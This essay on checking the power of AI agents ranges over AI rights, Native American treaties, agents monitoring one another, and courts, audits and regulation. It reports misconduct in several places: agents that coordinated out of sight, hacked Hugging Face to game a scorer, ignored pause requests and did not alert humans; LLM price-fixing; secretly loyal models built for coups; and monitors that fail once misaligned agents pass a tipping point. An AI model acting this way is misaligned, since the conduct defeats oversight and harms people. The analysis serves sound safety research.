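Rights might also help AI agents become strong enough not to need peace. An agent that can keep its earnings can buy computers, hire people and pay lobbyists. Salib and Goldstein reply that this is less likely to worsen conflict than it seems, because the rights also give the agents more to lose. They expect that where the rights make any difference, the effect will be good on balance.

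Their reply is about violence, but people could also lose their influence peacefully. Suppose people own assets worth 100 and spend everything they earn from them, while AI agents start with 1 and save enough to grow their wealth by 20% a year. After 26 years the agents own more than the people do, though nobody has stolen anything. One objection raised in response to Dwarkesh Patel's *Give AIs a stake in the future* is that people might then be talked into giving up control, even if they still had more say over governments than their wealth would suggest.

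Salib and Goldstein see little reason to give AI systems the vote, partly because politics often redistributes wealth without creating more. But they acknowledge that the agents might not feel secure without political rights. A commenter on *Beyond Control*, an essay in favour of AI rights, asks why people wouldn't pass a law to confiscate the agents' wealth once there was enough of it. Another replies that people would lose more in future trade than they gained. That may be true of people as a whole over many years, but a government facing an election soon might still prefer the money. That risk would give the agents a reason to seek political power.

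Assadi sees a further benefit in giving AI systems rights. If a system could demand wages, the company that trained it would recover the cost only if the system chose to share its earnings, so companies would have a commercial reason to make AI that wanted to share. But a system that was generous to its maker wouldn't necessarily care about anyone else, and companies would also have a commercial reason to lobby against the rights.

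### Treaties with Native American nations

The roughly 370 treaties that the United States ratified with Native American nations between 1778 and 1871 show what happened to legal promises as one side became much stronger. In the first treaty, the Delaware nation agreed to let American troops cross its land to attack the British. Henry Knox, George Washington's secretary of war, advised in 1789 that fifty years of friendly dealings would be cheaper than fifty years of coercion. In 1791, a Native confederacy killed more than 600 American soldiers in one battle in what is now Ohio. That year, in the Treaty of Holston, the United States guaranteed the Cherokees all the land they hadn't already given up.

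By 1830 the American population had grown from about 4 million to 13 million, and Britain had stopped supporting Native nations against the United States. The Cherokees, who numbered fewer than 20,000, had become closely tied to their neighbours' economy and way of life. They farmed, traded, published a newspaper and had a written constitution. But Georgia wanted their land, especially after prospectors found gold there. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, by only 102 votes to 97 in the House of Representatives.

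The Cherokees went to court. Georgia had sentenced a missionary, Samuel Worcester, to four years' hard labour for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until January 1833, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to protect Cherokee territory. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed a removal treaty without their government's authority. The Senate approved the treaty with one vote more than it needed, despite a petition against it with some 15,000 signatures. Soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokees from their homes in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 people died in the camps and on the journey west.

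Georgia's treatment of the Cherokee is strong evidence that a society can protect its own members' property while denying outsiders the same protection. The state gave away Cherokee farms in a lottery, and the winners respected one another's titles. White Americans didn't stop investing for fear that their own property would be taken next. The courts had already helped to establish this unequal protection. In 1823 the Supreme Court ruled that Native nations could occupy their land but couldn't sell it to private buyers.

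Assadi argues that removal wasn't in America's interest. He blames racist ideology and the government's inability to keep settlers out, and says that other nations then had less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars more costly. If he is right, rational AI agents might behave better. But the settlers got the land at once, and other people paid for the wars. AI agents could have the same problem unless they can stop individual agents from taking what they want.

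The law gave even less protection after the fighting ended. In an 1867 treaty, the United States had agreed that the Kiowas, Comanches and Apaches would lose no more reservation land unless three-quarters of their adult men consented. Congress opened more than two million acres of it to settlers even though too few men had consented. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could break such treaties and that judges shouldn't question its motives. Individual ownership didn't reliably protect people either. When the government divided tribal land in Oklahoma into private plots, local courts appointed guardians for many of the new owners, and some guardians stole the land or the oil money.

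But the treaties still mattered much later. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington state to take up to half of the harvestable salmon, and the Supreme Court largely upheld the ruling. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had never abolished the Creek Nation's reservation, which includes most of Tulsa. Oklahoma therefore couldn't prosecute major crimes by Native Americans there. The ruling didn't return any privately owned land, and the Court repeated that Congress could still break its promises if it did so clearly. Two years later, also by 5–4, the Court let Oklahoma prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations.

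Hanson's side can point out that Native nations won these cases long after they had any chance of winning a war. A legal promise can outlast the balance of power that produced it if the stronger society still values its own law. But by then Native Americans were also citizens who could vote, and many other Americans sympathised with them. The Cherokees lost their homes in 1838 even though they had the stronger legal argument.

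Humans have one advantage that the Cherokees lacked, because AI agents would be joining a legal system that humans wrote. The early colonists in New England were in a similar position to AI agents. In 1621 the Wampanoag leader Massasoit made a treaty with about fifty surviving settlers at Plymouth, who needed his people's help to grow food. The treaty kept the peace for more than half a century. By 1675 the colonists greatly outnumbered the Wampanoags, and war broke out soon after a Plymouth court hanged three Wampanoag men under English law.

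## AI agents as checks on one another

The Supreme Court ruled for the Cherokees in 1832, but nobody strong enough to enforce the ruling was willing to. People could end up in the same position if they became too weak to enforce laws against AI agents, unless other AI agents did it for them. Most people already rely on experts to check other experts. A patient who thinks her surgeon made a mistake can't judge the operation herself, so she asks another surgeon to look at the records and hires a lawyer to take on the hospital's lawyers.

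In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin (2023) argues for a society of separate AI individuals, each accountable for what it does. He thinks three common pictures of AI's future all lead to disaster: systems that serve corporations as slaves, a formless thing that spreads everywhere, and a single all-powerful machine.

Brin uses the term "reciprocal accountability" for AI agents checking one another. Rulers oppressed most people for thousands of years, and Brin, in *Anticipating Artificial Intelligence*, argues that rules did little to stop them until ordinary citizens had practical ways to hold the powerful to account. He has as little faith in rules programmed into machines. Instead, Brin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that people demand identification before doing business with any AI, and offer it electricity and memory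 in return for taking on a separate identity. Otherwise, an AI could change its name after every fraud and would have no reputation to lose. People would then set the AIs against one another, as they already do with lawyers.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, makes a related proposal but starts from the idea that general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. To write a financial report, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. Such a network could be hard to recognise as AGI, because no single agent in it would pass a test for general intelligence. A better program for assigning the work might also suddenly make the whole network more capable.

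To keep the network safe, they propose markets in which agents trade under rules that reward good behaviour, because they don't expect free competition to be enough. These markets would be separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, and people would check agents' output before it affected the outside world. An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), contrasts deliberately designed, closed markets like these with the open, unplanned agent economy that would emerge by default.

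Both proposals depend on four premises:

1. The agents have different goals, so they don't simply act together.
2. They fail independently, so a flaw in one agent doesn't also disable the agents that check it.
3. An agent gains by exposing another agent's misconduct.
4. People benefit from the rivalry.

Opposition parties in a healthy democracy meet these conditions fairly well. They want to replace the government, have their own staff and sources, and can win votes by revealing a scandal. Whether AI agents would meet the conditions depends on how developers train the agents and what the agents stand to gain.

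### Shared flaws

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence for their agents: the design of the market, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They expect this to work if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. If each layer misses one attack in ten and the layers fail independently, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. But if one attack in 20 exploits a flaw that all the layers share, those attacks get through, and a fifth layer with the same flaw wouldn't stop them.

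AI models seem to share flaws, even when different companies make them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they had different developers and designs. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, so the result doesn't show that two models would overlook the same fraud, but it is a reason to doubt that a second company's agent would be a fully independent check.

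Copies of one model are even more alike. Tomašev and colleagues note that this makes them easier to coordinate, because they are less likely to pursue conflicting goals. That helps a company that wants a thousand agents to finish a project, but it is a drawback if the company also wants them to report one another.

### Rewards for exposing a rival

Even copies of the same AI can usefully criticize each other if each one gains by proving the other wrong. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI debaters read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. A human judge who couldn't read the story then chose between the answers. Judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

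This supports Brin's comparison with lawyers, since the judges could use the debaters' disagreement despite knowing less than they did. But the judges had several advantages. Every question had a correct answer, the debaters had no way to agree on a story beforehand, and the judges could see which quotations really came from the text. A judge deciding whether an AI-designed power station is safe might have none of these advantages.

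Competition authorities also reward companies for exposing wrongdoing. In the United States, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape criminal prosecution, while the others still face it. The government made this protection more generous and more predictable in 1993, and confessions rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Each member now had to worry that another would confess first. But the scheme works only because the government can punish the companies that stay silent.

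### When monitors come from the population they monitor

Mohseni calculates when punishment would keep misaligned agents from spreading. He assumes that AI variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned agents leave some resources for people, while misaligned agents leave none, so without punishment the misaligned agents multiply faster.

Suppose aligned agents leave 10% of their resources for people and keep 90%. Monitors catch 40% of misaligned agents and take half of what each one has. On average, a misaligned agent loses 20% of its resources (0.4 × 0.5) and keeps 80%. That is less than the 90% an aligned agent keeps, so misaligned agents gradually die out.

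This assumes that the monitors are all reliable. If they come from the same population as the agents they monitor, some of them will be misaligned too, and in the model those monitors never report anyone. The more misaligned agents there are, the less likely each one is to lose anything:

| Share of agents that are misaligned | Chance of catching a misaligned agent | What a misaligned agent keeps | What an aligned agent keeps |
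|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Misaligned agents therefore die out if they start as less than half of the population, and take over if they start as more than half. The general formula for this tipping point is

tipping point = 1 − x_a / (σ × q₀)

Here x_a is the share that aligned agents leave to people, σ is the fraction of resources that monitors take from an agent they catch, and q₀ is the chance of catching a misaligned agent when every monitor is reliable. In the example, the tipping point is 1 − 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5.

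Small changes can move the tipping point a long way. If reliable monitors caught only 25% of misaligned agents, it would fall to 20% of the population. If they caught fewer than 20%, even a single misaligned agent could start a takeover. With the original monitors, the tipping point would also fall from 50% to 25% if aligned agents left people 15% of their resources instead of 10%, because misaligned agents would gain more by keeping that share for themselves.

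Mohseni advises drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor. Monitors who always caught 40% of misaligned agents would eventually eliminate them, even if 90% of agents were misaligned at the start. But it isn't obvious who these monitors could be, since humans may not understand what the agents are doing, and another company's agents, which might understand it, could share some of the same flaws.

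The model also assumes that an agent's growth depends only on the resources it keeps, whereas companies and customers now decide which AI models spread. Mohseni counts their decisions as a form of punishment, since a developer can retire a misaligned AI model and customers can abandon it. This protection depends on how well people can recognise misalignment, which he expects to become harder to spot as agents grow more capable.

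One very well-aligned system couldn't make up for less aligned ones. If several agents care about people to some extent, a gift to people from any of them satisfies them all, so each would rather another gave. In Mohseni's model, an agent gives only when every agent that cares more has already given everything it has. Generous agents also grow more slowly. As long as one agent with resources is insufficiently aligned, people's share eventually falls to what they need to match their pre-AI standard of living, or lower.

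### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI had the chance to report one another's misconduct to a human, and investigators found none that did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability, with some usual safeguards switched off, and intended each to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another.

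Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Some agents took charge and assigned work to others. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, including over 90% of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began.

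The agents apparently wanted to pass the test. Many already had an answer but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they hoped to find clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems. The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60 mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, calling it "a primary driver" of the incident. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check that worried the agents, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

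The agents had different tasks but didn't act as rivals. Some ran experiments because the results might help the others, even though doing so would probably ruin their own chances. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents free-riding on the group's work and found few explicit trades of favours. However, agents sometimes got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, and a few held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that had suggested it dropped the idea. The agents sometimes restrained one another, but only on details, and the attack continued.

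In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, though they didn't look for one. Others treated the message board as the proper authority and raised their concerns there.

This is strong evidence that agents from one developer won't reliably police one another, even when they can. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication resulted from training in which agents were supposed to work together. If so, different training might reduce it.

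But the incident doesn't show what agents from rival developers would have done, because none were present. OpenAI also didn't offer the agents a reward for reporting misconduct. They all wanted to get past what they thought was the same scorer, so they had much to gain from cooperating and little from exposing anyone. An Anthropic or Google agent instructed to look for cheating might have raised the alarm within an hour, or it might have joined in.

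An alarm also has to reach someone who acts on it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an earlier message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool detected suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents in the same kind of test but decided not to stop the run. The company did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

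The investigation itself relied on agents from the population under investigation. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators searched them with agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that these agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they would have had difficulty telling if the model had misled them.

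### Competitors that cooperate

Sellers in a market have opposing interests because each wants the others' customers, but they can all earn more if none of them cuts prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that even simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high by trial and error, without communicating.

Two programs that repeatedly set prices in a simulated market ended up with about 85% of the extra profit they would have earned by acting as a monopoly. If one cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Adding sellers weakened the collusion but didn't end it, as the figure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

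Language models can behave similarly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They instructed the agents to seek long-term profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents still settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far above.

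Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found collusion in simulated financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their trading programs learned independently but made more money than they would have by competing. The programs couldn't communicate, so a regulator looking for secret messages would not have detected the collusion. Sometimes the programs punished any trader that became too aggressive. In other cases they colluded without punishment because they all had the same flaw in how they learned. After an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, a program permanently avoided such trades, so all the programs became cautious and stopped competing for one another's profits.

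*Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, describes a simulation in which models from different developers ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year. The agents were told to do whatever it took to make money. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors, one of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to fix prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Claude also sent its rivals to expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap ones secret, so it was cooperating with them against the customers while trying to beat them.

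That was a game with no police and no real customers, and we can't infer much from one cartel about how often agents would form them. All these studies also gave the agents a reason to collude and no reward for reporting it. They show that different owners and opposing interests don't guarantee that agents will expose one another. A reward like the one for confessing to a cartel might change their behaviour if someone could verify the reports. Otherwise agents could earn rewards by falsely accusing their rivals.

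### Weaker peoples between rival powers

Even if AI agents remained real rivals, people might not benefit, though weaker peoples caught between stronger ones have sometimes succeeded. In 1701 the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, made peace with the French at Montreal and renewed their friendship with the English at Albany. For about half a century they stayed mostly neutral, and both empires courted them with gifts and trade, partly to keep them from joining the other side.

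Their position weakened soon after Britain conquered French Canada in 1760. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, reduced gifts to Native nations and restricted sales of gunpowder. Many nations around the Great Lakes went to war over this and other grievances in 1763, and won some concessions. When Britain's American colonies revolted, the Haudenosaunee split between the two sides, and American troops burned about forty of their towns in 1779. Britain gave up its claim to the region in the peace treaty of 1783, which didn't mention its Native allies.

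Siam, now Thailand, did better. It lay between Burma, which Britain ruled, and Indochina, which France was taking over. In 1896 the two empires agreed to leave central Siam independent, which kept their armies apart. Siam was the only country in Southeast Asia to escape colonisation, but it had to give up large territories to both empires.

Rivalry among its neighbors did not protect Poland, because taking Polish land was a convenient way for them to keep the peace with one another. In the early 1770s, Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire alarmed Austria and threatened to cause a wider war. Prussia promoted a settlement in which all three powers took land from Poland instead. Further partitions in 1793 and 1795 took the rest, and Poland ceased to exist as a state for more than a century.

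A weaker people seems to do best when each rival would rather leave it alone than let another take it, and when it still has something to offer or withhold. The Haudenosaunee had warriors and controlled important routes, and Siam was useful as a buffer. Humans might have similar leverage over competing groups of AI agents for as long as they controlled power stations or could decide which agents to license. If humans had nothing the agents needed, each group might still want to stop the others from taking human land and energy. But the groups could also agree to divide these among themselves, as Poland's neighbours did with Poland.

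## Human public institutions as a check on AI agents

Poland's neighbours could partition it because no higher authority could stop them. Inside a working state, generals, ministers and the heads of large companies could overpower any ordinary citizen, but they can't abuse that power so easily because other people have the job of stopping them. An institutional check is a rule or body that lets one actor detect, block or punish another's abuse of power. If such checks can restrain a president with an army, they might also restrain AI agents or the people who command them.

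President Yoon Suk Yeol tested South Korea's checks on power on the night of 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law, banned political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Members climbed over fences to get in, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his climb from his phone. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn. The Assembly impeached him eleven days later, the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, and voters chose Lee to replace him in June.

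The soldiers had guns and the members of parliament didn't, but many soldiers carried out their orders slowly or not at all. The court later credited the quick ending partly to them and to the citizens who had blocked their way. People across the country could follow events on live broadcasts while there was still time to act. The troops withdrew after the vote. The same constitution would have protected people much less if the president had sent machines that obeyed only him.

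### Officials who can refuse

Rulers can't storm a parliament by themselves, so they need many people to cooperate. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to attack the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within a day. But a few refusals achieve little if everyone else obeys. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, other officers led the army in, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

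In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could make soldiers and officials unnecessary to a coup. A head of state could replace them with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside an AI company could also secretly train a model to serve them. The model would behave normally in tests until armies and ministries relied on it, and might pass its loyalty on to the models it helped to build. A small group could also gain a decisive advantage in hacking, weapons design or strategy if it had the best AI to itself for long enough.

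Coup plotters wouldn't need to replace everyone with AI. Suppose a coup needs 5,000 people, and AI can do nine-tenths of their work. The plotters then need only 500, and can pick those least likely to object.

No army is close to this yet. Agents that write software can't hold a bridge or guard a television station, so a coup by force would also need large numbers of capable robots or drones. The danger from secret loyalties is harder to judge, because a well-hidden loyalty would leave little evidence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that outside experts look for such loyalties, that several institutions share access to the strongest systems, and that armed forces get their AI from more than one company. They also want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, as Alpha's officers did.

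### Courts, elections and auditors

Courts depend on others to enforce their rulings, by force if necessary, and nobody did so for the Cherokees. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock school that a federal court had ordered to integrate. President Eisenhower took control of the Guard and sent about a thousand paratroopers so that the students could enter, and they did.

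A court can restrain an AI company today because police can enter its offices and its managers can go to prison. A court can't imprison an agent, but it can order the owner of a data centre to disconnect the agent. The order would be useless if the agent ran on computers the court couldn't find, or if the agents guarding the data centre ignored the order.

People also need to know what happened to them before they can appeal. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how an automated system at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. Frontline staff relied on results they couldn't explain, so claimants had no meaningful way to contest them.

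Another British case ended better. In 2020, after the pandemic cancelled school exams, the government used an algorithm to assign grades, and it marked down many students from disadvantaged schools. Students protested, and within days the government went back to teachers' assessments. The students could see at once that their grades were lower than their teachers had predicted, and the teachers' assessments were ready to use. If software had done all the marking for twenty years, the government might have had no teachers' assessments to go back to.

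Elections have the same weakness. They let people dismiss a government without proving that it broke the law, so they are useful against abuses that courts can't reach. But a new minister who can't pay pensions without her predecessor's AI agents may be unable to change the decisions she inherited.

Auditors can check what voters and judges can't see, but how well they do this depends greatly on who chooses and pays them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment that changed this for some factories. The experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the legal limit, and the factories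 then polluted less.

This is good evidence that reforming audits can change behaviour, at least where an auditor can measure the problem. A second inspector can check an emissions reading by measuring the same chimney again, but there is no agreed way to measure what an AI agent will do when nobody is watching.

### AI as a fourth power

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think institutions need redesigning because they were built for people, the state and enterprises. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor. A system qualifies if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass it. For example, when a fraud-detection system flags a payment and the bank freezes the account, the customer has to respond to the decision even if no person made it. The classification doesn't imply that the system is conscious or deserves rights, since governments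 and courts already treat companies as actors without believing they have minds.

The framework divides power into five kinds, any of which AI could come to hold:

| Kind of power | What it is | How AI could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Giving or withholding money, work and resources | Buying and selling on its own; directing resources |
| Epistemic | Controlling data and information systems | Producing data and drawing conclusions from it |
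| Narrative | Shaping opinion and behaviour | Choosing what people see; acting as a companion |
| Authoritative | Getting obedience because others accept one's right to decide | Making decisions that people have delegated |
| Physical | Using force or controlling movement | Running robots and infrastructure |

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think AI's power is most obvious in the epistemic and narrative rows. They warn that control over information can lead to power in the other rows, since a ministry that relies on AI for its facts may also let it shape its policy options.

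The other three actors can already act as checks on AI. People can refuse to use a system, governments can ban it or switch it off, and companies control how they train it. To strengthen these checks, the paper borrows from James Madison, who helped design the US Constitution so that no single body would hold all the power. Local communities could veto the use of an AI system, for instance, and people could override it in high-stakes cases. Central bodies could demand evidence from developers, and the law would keep AI out of some decisions altogether, such as those on criminal sentences and asylum claims. The state would also run some of its own AI infrastructure so that it didn't depend entirely on companies.

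Another proposal is to make an AI system's authority expire unless someone renews it. This would shift the burden of persuasion from people who want to remove a system to people who want to keep it. But renewal can become routine. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

The comparison with Madison is weaker on AI's side of the balance. Madison wanted each branch of government to have both the means and a personal motive to resist the others. The paper's examples of what AI can do to the other actors include manipulating people's choices, displacing workers and moving faster than regulators. These could give AI power over people, but they wouldn't hold anyone to the rules.

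AI is also less separate from the other actors than the framework suggests. A company's agent that rejects an insurance claim is using the company's power, and the company has an incentive to blame the agent. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that calling AI an actor doesn't settle who should pay when it causes harm. They also warn of "governance theater", in which organizations add committees but nobody makes decisions.

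### Three ways to lose a decision

Even if every institution stays in place, people may gradually stop making its decisions, as in scenarios of gradual disempowerment. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide, to propose ways to measure this loss of human decision-making.

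Their central idea is the decisive coalition, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree, regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. On a council of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition.

People on such a council could lose decisions in three ways:

- **Disenfranchisement.** The council lets software issue all the parking permits, so no councillor decides who gets one.
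- **AI enfranchisement.** AI systems take seats on the council. If they have two of the five, every majority still includes a person. If they have three, they can outvote the people, and the people can't win a vote without them.
- **Agenda control.** People keep all five seats, but an AI system decides which three of forty possible sites for a new school they get to see.

Agenda control is the hardest to notice. Anyone who counted the seats would find only humans on the council, but the councillors couldn't choose a fourth site they had never heard of. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this kind of influence practically invisible.

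Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking which coalitions are decisive, how small the smallest ones are and who belongs to them. The process ends when a single minimal coalition decides everything. But this is also true under a human dictator, and in a jury that must be unanimous, where the only decisive coalition is all twelve jurors. Who belongs to the coalitions therefore matters more than how many there are.

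In practice, nobody can list every coalition in a health ministry. Boudreaux suggests simpler warning signs: how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks the system handles. A low override rate is ambiguous, though, because the system may simply be right. A ministry could test whether officials are checking the recommendations by inserting some it knows are wrong. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them.

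Boudreaux says people might not be able to reverse the process because the AI systems would have to agree to give up power, people might have lost the skills to take over, and removing systems from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want organisations to check whether they could still go back to human decisions. They also propose requiring a minimum number of people to take part in important decisions, such as military ones. This would help only if those people had the time and knowledge to disagree, since organisations could easily meet the requirement with people who approve whatever the AI systems recommend.

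### Agents that obey the law

If AI agents take over the work of officials, they might also take over the job of refusing unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey the law even when their users want them to break it. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which would commit crimes for their users. A court can punish a henchman's user afterwards, but not if the henchman has already helped the user take over the courts.

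The law would give these agents duties without the property rights and right to sue that Salib and Goldstein favour. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a precedent for this in Spanish tax law, under which an inheritance can be a taxpayer before the heirs accept it, even though it isn't a legal person.

The proposal matters most where agents would act for the state. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents will obey the law before giving them official power. Law-following agents might be a better safeguard than human soldiers. When Xu refused, the Chinese leadership found other officers, but if one copy of a model refuses an order, the other copies probably will too. This uniformity is also a danger, because someone could make the whole army obedient by retraining the model once.

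It's also often unclear what the law requires. The Supreme Court split 5–4 over whether the Creek reservation still existed, and an agent would have to act before any court had ruled. An agent that stopped whenever the law was uncertain would be useless to a busy ministry, but if it went ahead whenever a lawyer could defend the order, it might have helped Yoon, who insisted that his declaration of martial law was constitutional.

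Some laws also deserve to be broken. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required American officials to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Many Northerners hid them instead, and some juries refused to convict the rescuers. AI agents that strictly obeyed the law would have been very effective at capturing those who escaped. A government that controlled the legislature could also legalise its own abuses before ordering agents to carry them out.

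There is little sign that developers can reliably build such agents yet. Many of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems, which would have been a crime for a person, even though they recognised that they were exceeding their assignment. Tests may not show whether developers have succeeded if models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their account as only a first step.

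### Who would control the enforcer?

An enforcement agency would have to make companies build law-following agents and stop agents that broke the law. To do this reliably, it might need access to every large data centre, very capable AI of its own and the authority to shut systems down within minutes. The agency could then become the most powerful body in the country, and people would need protection from it instead. John Locke raised this objection to absolute monarchy in 1689. He thought it foolish for people to seek protection from one another by submitting to a ruler who could do them far more harm.

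A common answer is to divide the enforcer's powers. One body could look for violations, a court could rule on them, and a third body could disconnect the system. But this works only if the people in each body can refuse to cooperate with the others. If all three bodies relied on copies of the same model, whoever controlled the model would control all three.

AI therefore strengthens the objection. A police chief needs most of his officers to go along with him, but he would need nobody's agreement if obedient AI agents replaced them. Having no enforcer wouldn't solve the problem, because nothing would then check the strongest agents or their owners.

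The danger would be smaller if the agency could stop AI systems but not direct them, because it couldn't send them to arrest its opponents. It could still cause great harm by shutting down a hospital's systems, or help a friend by shutting down only his competitors', so courts would have to review what it did.

### Laws and promises in late 2026

Governments are far from creating an enforcer of that kind. The strongest public powers over AI developers are in the European Union. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models there have had legal duties since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,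 whichever is higher, though the company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

Illinois has taken up independent audits in a bill, SB 315. In these audits, outside auditors examine the developers, so the state doesn't need hundreds of AI specialists of its own. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that such audits will work much better if the developers don't choose and pay their own auditors.

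The US federal government relies mainly on developers' cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to advanced models a month before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The framework for these reviews was still secret in September, when a coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged Trump to release it. A confidential review may help officials find a dangerous flaw, but voters can't tell whether the officials acted on it.

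On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It adds no legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises to monitor its models, including for unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor checks the company's controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

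The accord leaves the companies to develop standards together and doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises, though the company might lose customers or provoke Congress into passing a law.

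The accord could still be useful if the auditors are competent and the boards listen to them. But a board works for the shareholders, who may lose money if it delays a model. The European Commission doesn't have that conflict of interest, and it can act against a company that disagrees with it.

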